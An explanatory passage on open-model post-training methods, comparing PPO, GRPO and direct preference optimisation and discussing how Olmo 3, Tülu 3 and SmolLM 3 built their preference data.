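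Even when a program checks the answers, a reward model can be used to initialize PPO's value model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* notes that the 32-billion-parameter model no longer needed a reward model at this stage after the switch from PPO to GRPO, which has no value model.

The preference data have changed more than the loss. According to Lambert, work around the time of Tülu 3 suggested that some responses should come from the model in training. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, another open model from 2025, instead took chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The reasoning is that the contrast between two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Labeling then takes very little work, because the larger model's answer can count as the better one without a judge. But this approach fits poorly with the experiments by Tang,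 Swamy and their colleagues, in which pairs close to the policy's own writing worked better. Olmo 3's later reinforcement learning stage does train on the policy's own responses.

Lambert recommends direct training on synthetic preference data as the starting point for most practitioners, and considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the initial model and the data. He helped develop the Ai2 models, so his advice and their recipes are not independent evidence. He also lists Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant, so developers outside Ai2 have used these methods too. Many developers of closed models publish too little about their post-training to show whether they use direct losses, reward models or both.
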